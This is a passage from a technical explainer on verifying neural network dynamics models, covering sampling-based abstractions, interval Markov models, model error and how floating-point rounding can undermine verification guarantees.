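Sampling can miss real edges, so Peper and colleagues used a statistical rule to decide when to stop sampling. If a tool draws states uniformly from the whole state space, each draw reveals one edge. An edge's mass is the chance that a single draw reveals it, which equals the share of the state space that takes that edge. The missing mass M is the total mass of the edges not yet revealed, so it is also the chance that the next draw reveals a new one.

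The Good–Turing estimate of M is c₁/N, where N is the number of draws and c₁ is the number of edges that have appeared exactly once. If many edges have appeared only once, there are probably others of similar mass that have not appeared at all. The estimate can be too low, so Peper and colleagues use an upper bound by McAllester and Schapire, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

M ≤ c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N)

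They illustrate the bound on a coarser unicycle grid with 1,000 cells. They take 10,000 samples, suppose that 12 edges appeared exactly once, and set δ to 0.05. The estimate is 12/10,000 = 0.0012, and the bound is 0.0012 + 0.0923 = 0.0935. Nearly all of the bound comes from the second term, which depends only on the number of samples and δ.

With 95% confidence, the samples have found every edge with a mass of at least 10%. This gives no information about individual edges, because each of the 1,000 cells occupies only 0.1% of the state space and no edge can have more mass than the cell it leaves. A missing mass of 9.35% could include every edge out of 93 cells.

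Sampling in the main experiment continued until the bound fell below 1% with 99% confidence. The bound's second term alone requires almost 1.2 million draws. The linear system and the car took just over 1.4 million each, and the unicycle took 19.3 million. The unicycle's abstraction has 216,000 cells, so a missing mass of 1% could still include every edge out of 2,160 of them. The formula also implies that about 145,000 of the unicycle's edges, a tenth of all those found, had appeared only once when sampling stopped. Each cell had received about 90 draws on average, and an edge taken by 1% of a cell has about a 40% chance of being missed in 90 draws.

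A small missing mass does not make the sampled abstraction sound, because one missing edge can invalidate a safety proof. Under the safe network f, the states from 11/6 to 2 step from B into U. They make up about 8.3% of [0, 2), so an abstraction without this edge could still meet a 10% limit on missing mass and wrongly classify all of B as safe. The limit also applies to a single uniform draw, while a trajectory takes many steps, most of which may fall in a small region. Even if each step were an independent uniform draw, a missing mass of 1% would give a 100-step trajectory a 63% chance of taking at least one unseen edge.

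The samples' higher verification rate, 27.1% against 22.0%, is therefore not a like-for-like gain. Some of the additional cells may be verified only because sampling missed real edges. The rate also counts only cells that are truly safe, so wrongly verifying an unsafe cell does not lower it. An abstraction that kept only edges leading towards the goal would score 100%. The sampled edges are more useful as witnesses alongside the polytopes, where they cannot weaken a proof.

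### The unknown share of the state space

For the network f, it is possible to compare the verdicts with the truth. The cut at 1.6 already proves every state below it safe. Adding a cut at 1.84 separates some of the states that certainly reach U:

| Cell | Exact image under f | Verdict | Share of [0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | [0.5, 1.5) | proved | 50% |
| [1, 1.6) | [1, 1.5] | proved | 30% |
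| [1.6, 1.84) | [1.3, 2.02) | unknown | 12% |
| [1.84, 2) | [2.02, 2.5) | refuted | 8% |

The analysis proves 80% of the interval safe, refutes 8% and leaves 12% unknown. The true boundary between safe and unsafe states is 1.75, which f maps to itself. Near this point f(x) = 3x − 3.5, so each step triples a state's distance from 1.75. States above 1.75 move up until they reach U, and states below it move down into the cells proved safe. So 87.5% of the interval is actually safe and 12.5% is unsafe.

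The unknown cell contains some states where the property holds and others where it fails, so no tighter bound can prove or refute the property for the whole cell. From 1.7, the trajectory continues to 1.6 and then 1.3, which lies in a proved cell, while from 1.8 it continues to 1.9 and then 2.2.

Working backwards shrinks the unknown part. The states in [1.6, 1.7) step into a proved cell, so they are safe, and the states in [1.78, 1.84) step into refuted cells, so they are unsafe. This leaves [1.7, 1.78), a third of the previous width. Each further backward step again divides the width by three:

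| Backward steps | Unknown interval | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1.6, 1.84) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | [1.7, 1.78) | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | [1.733, 1.76) | 86.67% | 12% | 1.33% |
| 3 | [1.744, 1.753) | 87.22% | 12.33% | 0.44% |

After 11 steps, less than a millionth of [0, 2) is unknown, but the unknown part never disappears. Any cell with 1.75 in its interior is mixed. If the engineer cuts exactly at 1.75 and puts that state in the lower cell, the cell just above the cut contains only unsafe states. Some of those states take arbitrarily long to leave, however, so the cell keeps an edge to itself, and the model checker cannot use the may graph to show that its states are unsafe.

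With more variables, the boundary is usually a surface instead of a point. If a grid has m intervals in each of n dimensions, a smooth surface passes through roughly mⁿ⁻¹ of the mⁿ cells, so about 1/m of the volume is mixed. Halving that share on a uniform grid multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for six variables. Splitting only the boundary cells still produces about 32 times as many boundary cells.

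#### Unknown because of loose bounds

The 12% figure holds only for exact images. With plain interval arithmetic, the same four cells leave all of [0, 2) unknown. The earlier bound of [0.3, 2.5] for the cell [1, 1.6) reaches U, and [0, 1) has an edge to [1, 1.6), so the proof fails for both cells. The bound for [1.84, 2) is [1.7, 2.82], which no longer lies inside U, so the refutation fails as well. Of the 100% unknown, 88 percentage points come from the bounds and 12 from the cells.

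Samples can help an engineer tell the two causes apart. If one trajectory from a cell enters a proved cell and another reaches the unsafe set, the starting cell is mixed and needs splitting. If all the samples from a cell agree, it is better to try tightening the bounds first, although the samples may have missed a rare exception. A cell can also be unknown only because of its successors, as A was in the original graph, where the cut had to be made in B.

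#### What the percentage measures

Volume is a better measure than cell count for comparing abstractions. Peper and colleagues refined a coarse unicycle grid from 8,000 cells to about 15,000, and with bounding boxes, the share of safe cells verified fell from 9.4% to 4.5%. Splitting cells cannot invalidate a proof that rests on may edges if the new cells inherit the excluded edges, so the fall may come mostly from counting cells. Splitting an unproved cell increases the number of unproved cells without changing their total volume.

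The unknown share also depends on the definition of "refuted". In the study of the automatically braking car, Akinwande and colleagues counted a cell as falsified if it contained at least one unsafe trajectory. By that rule, [1.6, 1.84) would be falsified, so f would have 20% of the volume falsified and none unknown. The volume also includes states that may never occur. If every trajectory starts in [0, 1), none enters the unknown cell, so the 12% is irrelevant to the safety of f.

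### Interval Markov models

Random disturbances can make a may graph useless for proofs. If each step adds Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, any cell can follow any other with some probability, however small, so the graph contains every edge. An interval Markov model avoids this by giving each edge a lower and an upper probability. As Samari and colleagues explain, the model is an interval Markov chain if the system has no control input, and an interval Markov decision process if a controller chooses among actions.

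*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) builds such a model for networks whose predictions have Gaussian noise added. Each state in C has its own probability of stepping into D. The lower probability on the edge from C to D must be at most the smallest of these, and the upper probability must be at least the largest. An upper probability of 0 means that every state in C steps into D with probability 0. A lower probability of 1 is the counterpart of a total must edge.

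To compute the two numbers, the tool first uses linear bounds to enclose the network's predictions for C in a box. It then changes coordinates so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. In these coordinates, the probability of landing in D is highest when the prediction is closest to the centre of D and lowest when it is farthest away, so the tool only has to evaluate a formula at two points of the box for each edge.

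#### From edges to satisfaction probabilities

The model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability that a trajectory from each cell satisfies the property. Suppose a cell has three successors, from which the probability of staying safe is 1, 0.9 and 0. The probabilities of moving to them lie in the intervals [0.6, 0.9], [0.1, 0.3] and [0, 0.1]. The lower limits add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the model checker to distribute.

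- For the lowest probability of staying safe, it gives as much as possible to the worst successors. The edges get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.87.
- For the highest, it gives as much as possible to the best successor. The edges get 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the result is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.99.

The model checker repeats this calculation for every cell, each time using the latest values of that cell's successors. The true probability for every state in a cell lies between the cell's two final values.

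For a required probability of 0.95, a cell is then "yes" if its lower value is at least 0.95, "no" if its upper value is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. The cell in the example is undecided because 0.95 lies between 0.87 and 0.99. If the required probability were 0.85, the cell would be "yes".

#### The gap as a measure

The gap between a cell's two values measures how much the abstraction leaves unknown about its probability of staying safe. Suppose each step of the network f, with the four cells above, also adds a random disturbance uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Trajectories from the two lower cells still stay safe with probability 1. From [1.84, 2), every state has at least a 60% chance of stepping into U and otherwise stays in the cell, so it eventually reaches U with probability 1. These three cells have a gap of 0. For [1.6, 1.84), the probability of staying safe can be anything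 from 0 to 1, so the gap is 1.

The average gap is 0.25 if all cells count equally and 0.12 if they are weighted by volume. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) uses the equally weighted average, which equals the volume-weighted average when all cells are the same size.

In this example, the gap reflects differences between states in the same cell. No sequence of disturbances can push a trajectory into U if it starts below 1.7, and every trajectory that starts above 1.8 enters U. Between 1.7 and 1.8, the probability of staying safe falls gradually from 1 to 0, and by symmetry it is one half at 1.75. Smaller cells would have smaller gaps, and for a requirement of 0.95, the undecided cells would occupy only a narrow band around the state where the probability is 0.95.

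Adams and colleagues score each cell by multiplying its gap by the total width of the probability intervals on the edges into it, then split the cells with the highest scores. For a model of an overtaking car with three state variables, this produced about 10,000 cells, a fifth of what a uniform grid at the finest resolution would need, and took 36 minutes. Their largest test had five state variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. It ended with about 15,000 cells after two hours, including an hour and a half spent building the abstractions.

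#### More data or smaller cells

When a model is learned from data, a cell can be undecided because the data are limited or because the cell is too large. Jackson and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing a learned model with the true equations on the same cells. Any cell still undecided with the true equations was too large and needed splitting, and more data would not have settled it. With 100 data points, learning error accounted for most of the undecided area. With 500 and 2,000 points, the result moved closer to that of the true equations, but the improvement slowed as the dataset grew.

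Smaller cells also have diminishing returns, and the average gap levelled off as Jackson and colleagues increased the number of cells from 37 to 1,601. With 1,601 cells, bounding the images took 482 seconds, while the final model checking took about a quarter of a second. A nonlinear example with 16,384 cells took 91 hours. In that example, the undecided area grew when they extended the property from one step to an unlimited number of steps, partly because some cells had possible edges to themselves. Edges of this kind also prevented many of the unicycle proofs.

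#### Smaller gaps on the same cells

A richer model can reduce the gap without splitting any cell. Suppose every state in a cell has a 90% chance of stepping into one of two safe cells and a 10% chance of stepping into one of two unsafe cells, and the state determines which cell in each pair. An interval model limits the probability of each unsafe cell separately to at most 0.1. The model checker must allow for 0.1 in both at once, so its lower bound on the probability of safety is 0.8. If the model also limits the combined probability of the two unsafe cells to 0.1, the lower bound is 0.9. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses such limits on clusters of cells and proves that they give a higher lower bound and a smaller gap than existing interval methods on the same cells. These limits resemble set-valued must transitions.

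Another way is to estimate each coordinate separately. With five coordinates and ten intervals in each, the next state can fall into 100,000 cells, but describing the coordinates one by one takes only 50 numbers. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reports lower bounds up to 25 percentage points higher than those of an ordinary interval model, with up to 23 times less memory. Given the current state, the randomness in each coordinate must be independent of the others, and the engineer must know how fast each coordinate of the dynamics can change.

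#### Keeping unseen edges in the model

An interval model can also account for edges that no sample has revealed, which the sampled unicycle graph left out. *DARSY* (2026) describes a tool that uses two batches of samples for each cell and action. A small first batch selects the likely successors. The second batch gives a probability interval for each of them and an upper limit on the probability of landing anywhere else. The tool assigns this remaining probability to an extra state that counts as failure, so an overlooked successor can lower the guaranteed probability but cannot raise it. Because the second batch is independent of the first, the intervals are valid whichever successors the first batch selects.

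For example, if none of 1,000 samples lands outside the selected successors, we can say with 99.9999% confidence that the probability of landing outside is at most about 1.4%. Each interval needs such high confidence because thousands of intervals must all be correct. With 10,000 intervals, a one-in-a-million chance of error for each keeps the chance of any error at or below 1%.

The result combines two probabilities that an engineer should report separately. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) nests one inside the other, stating that, with a given confidence in the data, a trajectory is safe with at least a given probability. More samples can raise the confidence or narrow the intervals, but they do not make the system safer.

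### Yes, no and undecided in a learned latent space

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, sort cells into the same three classes without using probabilities. They train an encoder, a network that compresses a state with many variables into a point in a two-dimensional latent space. They learn how these points move, then divide the latent space into cells. Several original states can share one latent point and move to different places, so a point may have several possible next points. Their abstraction is an ordinary may graph whose edges cover all of them, with at least 99.99% confidence.

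The property requires the system to reach a goal while avoiding any obstacles. The table gives the average share of the latent space in the "yes" class over five trials:

| System | Proved share of the latent space |
|---|---|
| Three variables | 99.999% |
| Six variables | 100% |
| Six variables, with an obstacle | 47.29% ± 11.25 |
| Robot with 26 variables, mostly distance readings | 48.15% ± 3.55 |

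Compression made some of these proofs possible. Without it, more than 50 minutes of computation on the six-variable system proved reachability only for cells already inside the goal. For the three-variable system, a learned abstraction of the original space failed because slowly changing variables gave cells edges to themselves. The encoder removed those edges by mixing slow and fast variables.

The percentages refer to latent volume, and the encoder can stretch some regions and shrink others. So 48.15% of the latent space may not correspond to 48.15% of the robot's possible states, or of the states it visits.

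Being in the "no" class also does not prove that a state is unsafe. Reed and colleagues enlarge the obstacle when they map it into the latent space, which keeps the "yes" class sound but puts some safe states in the "no" class. When they simulated the six-variable system from states in the "no" class, about 40% of the trajectories hit the obstacle, and the rest avoided it and reached the goal. Cells that contain both safe and unsafe states should be counted as unknown.

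## Noise, model error and rounding

The verdicts on f and g assume that every state has exactly one next state and that the network computes it without error. In practice, noise may disturb each step, the network's predictions of the real system may be slightly wrong, and the computer running the network rounds the results. Each of these leaves a small set of possible next states instead of one.

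### Two meanings of "must" under a disturbance

Suppose a disturbance can add any amount between −δ and δ to the network's output at every step. To exclude an edge from C to D, a verifier must show that no state in C reaches D under any disturbance, so it widens its outer bound by δ on each side. A witness for the edge is a state in C and a disturbance that together lead into D.

A total must transition from C to D now has two readings. In the modal reading, every state in C has at least one possible next state in D. In the strong reading, all possible next states of every state in C lie in D, as in the must sets of Akinwande and colleagues.

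The unsafe network g maps the cell K = [1.44, 1.5) onto [2.02, 2.2). With disturbances of up to 0.05, the state 1.44 can step to anywhere between 1.97 and 2.07. Every state of K can step into U, so the edge from K to U is total in the modal reading. It is not total in the strong reading, because some disturbances take 1.44 to a state below 2. With disturbances of up to 0.02, the edge is total in both readings.

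The modal reading is enough to refute safety, because safety requires that no trajectory reaches U. Guaranteeing that the system reaches a goal requires the strong reading, because a modal edge to the goal would prove only that a favourable disturbance leads there. A strong edge also refutes safety, but requiring one would miss the violations from 1.44.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) uses a logic with a separate operator for each case. The formula [α]Q means that Q holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩Q means that Q holds after at least one. The first formula is false exactly when Q fails after at least one run.

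### When the real system differs from the network

Suppose the real system h differs from the model f by at most ε at every state. A disturbance of size ε can take any value in its range, so a violation under one value can actually happen. The model error has the same bound, but its value at each state is fixed and unknown to the engineer, so a violation that depends on a different value may never happen. Refuting the safety of the real system therefore requires the strong reading.

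Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) point out the same asymmetry in *Neural Abstractions*. If a network is safe under every disturbance up to its error bound, the real system is safe too, but the real system may still be safe when some of those disturbances make the network unsafe.

The table shows when an edge's status carries over from the network to the real system:

| Edge from C to D | Condition on the network |
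|---|---|
| excluded | every point of f(C) is more than ε away from D |
| witnessed by x | every point within ε of f(x) lies in D |
| total must | every point within ε of f(C) lies in D |
| set-valued must | every point within ε of f(C) lies in one of the listed cells |
| onto must, one variable | D lies inside f(C) with at least ε to spare at each end, and f and h are continuous |

The proof that f is safe cuts B at 1.6. The images of A and [1, 1.6) contain nothing above 1.5, so the real next states from these cells are at most 1.5 + ε. If ε is below 0.1, the two cells have no edge to [1.6, 2) or U, and the real system is safe. Cutting B at 1.66 instead would raise the limit on ε to 0.16, close to 1/6, the highest limit possible for f.

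The trajectory 0.95, 1.45, 2.05 exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.05, which shows that g is unsafe. In the real system, the first step from 0.95 ends within ε of 1.45. The slope of g there is 3, so the second step triples this difference and adds an error of up to ε. The real state after two steps is therefore at least 2.05 − 4ε, so it is in U for ε up to 0.0125.

The version with cells tolerates a slightly smaller ε. The witnessed edge from A to K requires 1.45 to be at least ε above the left end of K, which limits ε to 0.01. The total edge from K to U has a margin of 0.02, so the whole argument holds for ε up to 0.01. Starting K at 1.4375 would balance the two margins and bring the limit back to 0.0125.

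It can be worth searching further after finding the first violation, because another may tolerate much larger errors. The trajectory 0.99, 1.49, 2.17, for example, still refutes safety with errors of up to 0.0425. A longer argument allows any error bound ε below 0.1. Since g(x) is at least x + 0.1 everywhere, the real state rises by at least 0.1 − ε at each step, so every trajectory reaches U.

The onto edge from A to K has no margin, because the image of A and the cell K both end at 1.5. With a narrower cell, [1.44, 1.48), the onto edge and the total edge that follows it both hold for ε up to 0.02, provided the real system is continuous.

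### Errors over many steps

Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, which for f and g is the steepest slope, and let eₖ be the largest possible difference between the real and the predicted state after k steps. The network carries two states that are eₖ apart to next states at most L·eₖ apart, and the real step differs from the network's by at most ε. This gives

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

If both start from the same state, then e₀ = 0 and

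eₖ ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

| Lipschitz constant | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5ε | 1.94ε | 2.00ε |
| 1 | 2ε | 5ε | 10ε |
| 3 | 4ε | 121ε | 29,524ε |

Using the slopes along the trajectory gives a tighter error bound than using the steepest slope everywhere. The trajectory 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.2 of g ends 0.2 above the limit. With a slope of 3 at every step, the error could reach 40ε, so the violation would be certain only for ε up to 0.005. But the slope has absolute value 1 until the last step, where it is 3, so the error is at most 10ε and the violation is certain for ε up to 0.02.

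Errors do not accumulate in this way when a proof uses whole cells, because an edge's guarantee covers every state in the cell, including those reached through earlier errors. The safety proof for f therefore holds for any number of steps. The same is true of total edges. Under f, the cell [0.9, 1.6) has the image [1, 1.5], so it has a total edge to itself with a margin of 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a real trajectory that enters this cell stays there forever, even though the table's error bound for a single predicted trajectory is 295 after ten steps.

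Some safety proofs leave no margin for error. Teuber and colleagues give the example of a robot that can stop or drive towards a wall, but cannot reverse. In each control cycle, it chooses a speed low enough not to hit the wall before the next cycle. This is provably safe in exact arithmetic, but at the wall the robot must choose a speed of exactly zero, and the slightest error can push it into the wall. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated errors can still carry the robot forward. The fix is to let the robot reverse and to choose a speed that remains safe after adding the largest possible error. Teuber and colleagues also found that an existing adaptive cruise control strategy, proved safe in exact arithmetic, failed under small errors in its output, and they modified it.

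### Where a bound on the error comes from

If the real system's equations are known, a solver can prove a bound on the model's error. Abate and colleagues train a network on sampled states, then use an SMT solver to search the whole region for a state where the error is too large. If the solver finds one, they add it and nearby states to the samples and train again. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds throughout the region. Mathiesen and colleagues, who also certify such bounds, note that the bound can vary across the region, so an engineer could widen each cell's image by that cell's error bound. The bound doesn't apply to states outside the region. The safety proof of f needs the bound only for states below 1.6, because every trajectory from A stays below 1.6.

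Both methods use the network as a simpler substitute for equations that someone already has. When the equations are unknown, a bound needs an assumption about how irregular the real system can be. Reed and colleagues learn from noise-free measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every state. The error is then at most

σ(x) · √(B² − d)

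Here d is a correction computed from the data, and B is an assumed limit on how irregular the true function is. The bound is usually tight near the measurements and looser far from them. If B is too small, the guarantee fails.

A cruder bound on a neural network's error uses slopes. Suppose that neither the network nor the real system has a slope above 3, and that exact measurements every 0.01 show errors of at most 0.02. No state is more than 0.005 from a measurement, and the error changes by at most 6 per unit of distance, so it is at most 0.02 + 6 · 0.005 = 0.05 everywhere. This bound is enough for the safety proof of f. The limit on the real system's slope still has to come from outside the data, for instance from physics.

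Without a bound on ε, "proved" and "refuted" apply only to the network. A low average error on test data is not enough to extend these results to the real system, because the error may be large in the states that determine whether the system is safe. An engineer can test a refutation by starting the real system, or a trusted simulator, at 0.95 and checking whether it exceeds 2 after two steps, but no finite set of experiments can confirm a safety proof in the same way.

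### When rounding creates an impossible edge

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and the computer rounds after almost every operation. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so a step that they rule out can still occur when the network runs.

Suppose an engineer cuts B at 1.5. The image of A under f is [0.5, 1.5), so an exact analysis excludes the edge from A to [1.5, 2). The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.99999994. For this input, f adds 0.5, and the exact sum lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The standard rounding rule rounds it up to 1.5. The input is in A and its computed next state is in [1.5, 2), so the input is a witness for an edge that the verifier has proved impossible. With 64-bit numbers, the sum is exact and the step ends below 1.5.

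An engineer can treat rounding as another model error with a very small ε. In this example the error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the margin of 0.1 in the safety proof for f is more than a million times larger. A verdict that covers both the real system and the network as it runs on a computer needs two bounds, one on how far each differs from the exact network. The verifier's arithmetic can also round, so its bounds have to be rounded outwards.

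Onto edges are more fragile, because a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic is not continuous. Under f, the edge from B to itself is onto, and the states that step into [1.5, 2) are essentially those between 5/3 and 11/6. There are about 1.4 million 32-bit floating-point numbers between 5/3 and 11/6 and about 4.2 million in [1.5, 2), so the computed steps miss at least two thirds of the numbers in [1.5, 2). A violation found through onto edges therefore needs to be confirmed by running the deployed network.

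Rounding can also break assumptions that verifiers make about individual neurons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at 15.000003. A verifier that bounds SoftSign by evaluating it at the two ends of an interval could therefore miss values that the function takes inside the interval.

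### Documented cases

Most documented cases concern image classifiers, where the verifier proves that a network gives the same answer for every image within some distance of a given one. This set of images corresponds to a cell, and an image in the set for which the network gives a different answer is a witness for an excluded edge.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such witnesses. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove the property. Then they took the permitted image closest to a different answer and made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network calculation and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest and least accurate implementation accounted for 32 of these successes. The darkened images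 were chosen to have almost no margin, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images too.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally verified. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false guarantees only at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. A search around the test images at the usual distances found none.

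Murray then tampered with one of the networks, adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, so exact analysis alone cannot distinguish the tampered network from an ordinary one. However, it multiplied the rounding error by about a million. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently.

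The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid such sums in a classifier to act as switches. On one graphics processor, a manipulated network classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time.

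Tests covered eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them detected the easiest switch that depends on the order of additions. None detected the hardest such switch or the switch that depends on the number of digits. The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, although other orders of addition would activate it.

If the order of floating-point operations varies between runs, the deployed network has a set of possible next states. Szász and colleagues define the problem this way. A safety proof then has to cover every order.

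Numerical differences between machines can also affect refutations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The number of results counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample rose from 62 under strict scoring to 495 with the tolerance, mostly because of one tool. These near misses show how many proofs had almost no margin, although they are not violations in exact arithmetic.

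### Remedies

If the order of operations is fixed, interval arithmetic gives valid bounds as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one with the lowest or highest result, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. Special software libraries can make every run use the same order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they reduce speed and require engineering effort.

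Murray's method avoids the search by bounding the rounding error for every order at once. The bound grows from layer to layer as

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_ℓ₋₁ + β_ℓ

where α_ℓ is roughly the most that layer ℓ can stretch a difference and β_ℓ is the layer's own rounding error. This is the recursion for model error with layers in place of steps. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format. On four of five image classifiers with 32-bit arithmetic, it kept at least 98.3% of the share of test images that exact analysis had shown to be both robust and correctly classified. On the fifth it kept 76.6%. It certified nothing for the tampered networks or for 16-bit arithmetic. For a dynamics model, a bound of this kind could supply the rounding part of ε.

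Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%.

Engineers can also choose arithmetic that is easier to analyse. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value eliminates the error.

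Teuber and colleagues first prove that a controller is safe for an unlimited time under any error up to some bound. They then use a tool called Daisy to generate fixed-point code, which stores numbers as scaled integers, with an error within that bound. They apply this method to adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance.
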